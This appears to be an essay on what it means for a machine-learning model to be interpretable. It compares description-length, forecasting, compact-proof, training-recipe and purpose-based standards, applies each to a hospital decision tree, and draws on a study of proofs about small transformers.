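Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people have so far meaningfully understood only what they can describe compactly. Researchers also use description length to study training. Some networks appear to memorize their training examples for a long time and then suddenly do well on new ones, which researchers call grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the network's internal complexity, measured by description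 length or similar quantities, typically falls at that point. This makes sense if the network has replaced a long list of examples with a rule.

This definition works badly for the chain of ten parabolas. "Apply $4x(1-x)$ ten times" is a short and faithful description, but it doesn't let anyone guess whether a slightly larger input will raise or lower the output. The length of a description also depends on what its reader already knows. "Rapidities add" is enough to explain the network for combining velocities to a physicist, but other readers would need a longer description.

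The formula also gives every exception the same weight, even if the ten exceptions are the patients who most need intensive care. A shorter explanation isn't always the most useful to people, either. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* (2025) points out that researchers have consistently put the correctness of explanations ahead of how easily people understand them, so they know little about the consequences of favouring simpler ones.

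### Forecasting the model's answers

One can give someone the explanation and see whether she can predict the model's answers, without measuring the explanation itself. The Alignment Forum post *how transparency changed over time* describes early models as interpretable in this sense. If the model was something like a small tree or a short set of rules, a person could reproduce its decision in her head and predict what it would do with new inputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that users' trust in a model depends directly on how well they can understand and predict it.

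Philosophers have proposed similar tests for understanding in science, and *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) applies them to models. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski ask whether people can reason about a model, manipulate it and work out what would happen if something were different. De Regt and Dieks ask whether they can anticipate its behaviour in broad terms without calculating. The doctor with the hospital's tree can't do this for the new blood-pressure drug.

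A forecasting test needs a comparison group, because people can often predict a good model without knowing anything about it. Suppose a model and a doctor each get 95 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor predicts the model's answers by giving her own diagnoses, she will be right in 90.5 percent of all cases but in only 5 percent of the cases the model gets wrong. The test should therefore include many of the model's mistakes, as well as cases in which the tester changes one fact and asks whether the model's answer will change.

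A computer program could make the forecasts instead of a person, which would allow many more tests. But a program can get a perfect score by containing a copy of the model, so the tester has to limit the length of the explanation or the amount of computation. The result will depend on those limits.

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. In Lange's example, two models multiply by different methods, and an explanation of either would predict all the answers of both.

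### How short a proof can be

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation by using it to prove something about the model. They look for a number $b$ for which they can guarantee that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{right answer},\ \text{model's answer})\big]\ \ge\ b,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs and $f$ scores each answer. In their experiments $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $b$ is a guaranteed accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high $b$ with a short calculation.

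They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no layer of ordinary neurons. They interpreted one in detail and checked that the same explanation held for the others. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. For example, if the numbers are 3, 17, 18 and 5, the 18 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 17 gets nearly all the rest.

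The most obvious proof, which requires no understanding of the network, runs it on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output comes from separate paths, which combine in a way that reduces the number of cases to check. To prove that the network is right about 5, 9, 40 and 12, it is enough to prove that it is right about sequences that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 12, and whose other numbers are all 5s or all 9s. The number of combinations to check then grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$.

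Even shorter proofs use the explanation itself. For example, if attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is, a proof can use a simpler version of that part of the network and add an allowance for the error. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the amount of calculation rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
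|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation, with careful estimates | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Use the explanation, with cruder estimates | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.92 percent in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation isn't exact, and Gross and colleagues have to assume the most harmful values for the parts it leaves out. (Gao and colleagues instead froze the parts outside their circuits at average values.) The cruder estimates take the worst case for each of two quantities separately, even if the two worst cases can't occur together.

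To measure how much each proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count is about a billion for the proof that tries every sequence and about 8,000 for the proofs that use the explanation. Among proofs of similar length across the 151 networks, the guarantee was usually better when the network's attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. This is good evidence that the method can give better guarantees when an explanation is more faithful, at least for very small networks.

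Small errors are a serious obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of either +0.1 or −0.1 to a score. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1 in size. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show why the signs won't all agree. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't guarantee that it is ever right. Gross and colleagues met a version of this problem even in a one-layer model. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

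*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) endorses compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of a mechanistic explanation together, however researchers arrived at it. But a proof covers only the property in its theorem. If someone proved that the hospital's tree was right for at least 95 percent of patients, the doctor still wouldn't know which patients it might get wrong. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

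### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that people will be able to understand the weights of a capable network, and recommend studying how the network learned them. A network that recognizes objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, and students learn how that code works. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them.

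They argue that this difference comes from the world. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a Go position. Recognizing objects is also hard to summarize because it depends on so many separate facts. No general principle would let someone work out, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. A network that has learned thousands of such facts has to store them somewhere.

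Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone understands a network if they know its architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how training changes the weights). Someone who knows these can build variants and apply the same ideas to new problems. By this standard, people already understand many of the networks they train. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but they doubt that any compact description could perform the same complex tasks.

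They also reject the comparison with a gas, whose behaviour people can predict from its temperature and pressure. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be different and keep traces of its whole history. But some artificial networks are more like a gas. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to keep track of every neuron. A network that recognizes objects may not have such a short summary.

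Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic about the comparison with physics. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict a network's overall properties, such as its performance and some statistics of its weights, from the training process. As evidence that this is possible, they cite simple cases with exact solutions, laws that relate performance to scale, and patterns that recur in very different networks. Because every weight and training step can be measured, they see the main difficulty as "not opacity, but complexity".

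Simon and colleagues don't expect the theory to describe everything. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A law that predicts a network's average error could be very useful to the engineers who train the network, even if a doctor couldn't use it to predict the network's output for one of her patients.

The pneumonia networks of the 1990s are a hard case for Lillicrap and Kording's standard. The researchers knew how the networks were trained and had the data, but they couldn't tell from this what the networks had learned besides the asthma pattern. The same training code could produce a safe model from one hospital's records and a dangerous one from another's.

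### What a patient, an engineer and an auditor need

When a complicated model diagnoses a patient, she may want to know which of her symptoms mattered. Creel discusses LIME, a program that answers such questions by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's outputs for similar cases. For a flu diagnosis, it might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons. This is much more useful to her doctor than the activity of a thousand neurons, even though the complicated model never used such a list.

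An engineer needs to know what to fix. Researchers at Google had a network generate images it would classify as dumbbells, and many included an arm. Its training data probably had too few pictures of dumbbells without someone lifting them. Engineers can correct this by training the network on more pictures of dumbbells alone, without knowing which neurons respond to arms.

An auditor may need to know where the data came from. Some courts use risk scores that depend on a defendant's previous arrests. If the police arrest people of one race more often for the same offences, the score will carry over that bias. Creel points out that an auditor couldn't discover this from the algorithm or the code alone.

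On this view, a model is interpretable if the people who use or examine it can learn what they need for their purpose. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar position on medicine, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may stop people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or from getting the best decisions out of clinicians and the model together. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, goes further. He thinks explanations may never keep up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems to, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

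Defining interpretability by purpose works badly when nobody has thought of the right question. Caruana and colleagues, for example, weren't looking for errors in the heart-rate data when they saw the odd curve. A company could also choose an easy purpose, meet it and advertise its model as interpretable. A claim that a model is interpretable is informative only if it specifies the purpose and whose purpose it is.

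### Do people need the word at all?

If patients, engineers and auditors need different things, we may not need a general notion of interpretability. Räz reports that the philosopher Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), holds that the word lacks a clear meaning and questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. This view has some appeal, because a hospital can find out whether a model is accurate for older patients by testing it on them, and may not need anyone to interpret the model.

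Räz agrees that interpretability isn't a single property, but thinks people can still say clearly what it means for a given type of model. He draws his evidence from models that almost everyone considers simple. In a linear model, each input has a constant effect, so a person who knows how the output changes at one point knows how it changes everywhere. In a decision tree, a person can't infer the answer for one group of patients from the answer for another, but a drawing of the tree shows how it divides patients into groups. People therefore understand these two models for different reasons. The only functions that belong to both types are those that give the same answer for every input.

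He finds the same split in MARS, a method that combines features of linear models and trees. A MARS model adds up terms such as

$$(x_1-3)_+\,(7-x_2)_+,$$

where the plus sign means that any negative value becomes zero. This term is 6 when $x_1$ is 5 and $x_2$ is 4, but it is zero whenever $x_1$ is below 3 or $x_2$ is above 7. When the program chooses how many terms to keep, it counts both extra variables and extra splits as complexity. Someone has to decide how much each should count, and Räz says no theory settles this.

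Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on at least four things: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the curves for single inputs are, and how the inputs interact. Ordinary deep networks do badly on all four. Improving a model on one can make it worse on another. An additive model allows complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS allows some interactions but keeps the curves simple. Räz therefore doubts that a single score could rank all models.

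He answers Krishnan with a comparison to mathematics. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, but they can still check whether a proof is acceptable. Similarly, people can understand models by different means and still be clear about what they have understood. This is a good reply to the charge that "interpretability" has no clear meaning, but it doesn't show that a hospital should want interpretability for its own sake. The hospital could still ask what it would do with the understanding.

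### One tree, different verdicts

The hospital's tree has a label on every question and no summary. The definitions disagree about whether it is interpretable.

| Standard | Does the labelled tree meet it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing the run | Yes, because the hospital can record each patient's twenty answers |
| Knowing the structure | In part, because the map is complete but has a million small parts |
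| Knowing the algorithm | No, unless a list of a million rules counts as high-level |
| Short description | No |
| Forecasting | Yes for one patient, no for the effect of a new drug on the ward |
| Short proof | Largely yes |
| Understanding the recipe | Yes |
| Fitness for a purpose | Yes for a patient who wants reasons, no for the doctor planning for the drug |

The tree fails on description length because its shortest known description is the whole tree, which is long. Naming one of 60 facts takes 6 bits, so the tree's questions and answers together take about 7.3 million bits, as much text as two average novels. A shorter description may exist, but the labels don't provide it.

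The same tree also does well if we judge it by how much it shortens proofs. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the tree flags every patient with dangerously low blood pressure. There are $2^{60}$ possible combinations of facts, about a billion billion, but a program only has to check the tree's 1,048,576 endings. That makes the proof about a trillion times shorter than one that checks every combination, although the auditor may still not know how the tree treats other patients. Gross and colleagues would presumably give more credit to a summary that shortened the proof further.

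The recipe is also short. A standard program for growing trees tries the possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the patients who needed intensive care from those who didn't, and repeats this within each group. A student can learn this in an afternoon, but it would be just as easy to understand if nobody had labelled the questions, so readable parts don't help a model meet Lillicrap and Kording's standard.

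Labels matter most for the patient and the doctor. If the questions were labeled only "fact 17" or "fact 42", a program could check the proof just as easily, but the patient wouldn't understand her reasons and the doctor couldn't tell which questions the drug would affect.

Some verdicts also change if the hospital replaces its tree with a random forest. The recipe for a forest is nearly as short as the one for a tree, and a nurse could still work out one patient's answer by counting votes. But the auditor could no longer complete the proof by checking each ending separately, because the answer depends on combinations of endings from different trees. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that trees lose every kind of transparency in an ensemble, which is too strong for some of these standards.

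Forecasting is probably the best of these standards for a claim about a whole model, provided that the person has only a short description and the test includes altered inputs. It comes closest to what the doctor wants when she asks about the new drug. If someone found an accurate summary of the tree with 20 endings, the doctor could learn it and forecast much of the drug's effect. The summary would also shorten the description and many proofs, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the recipe.
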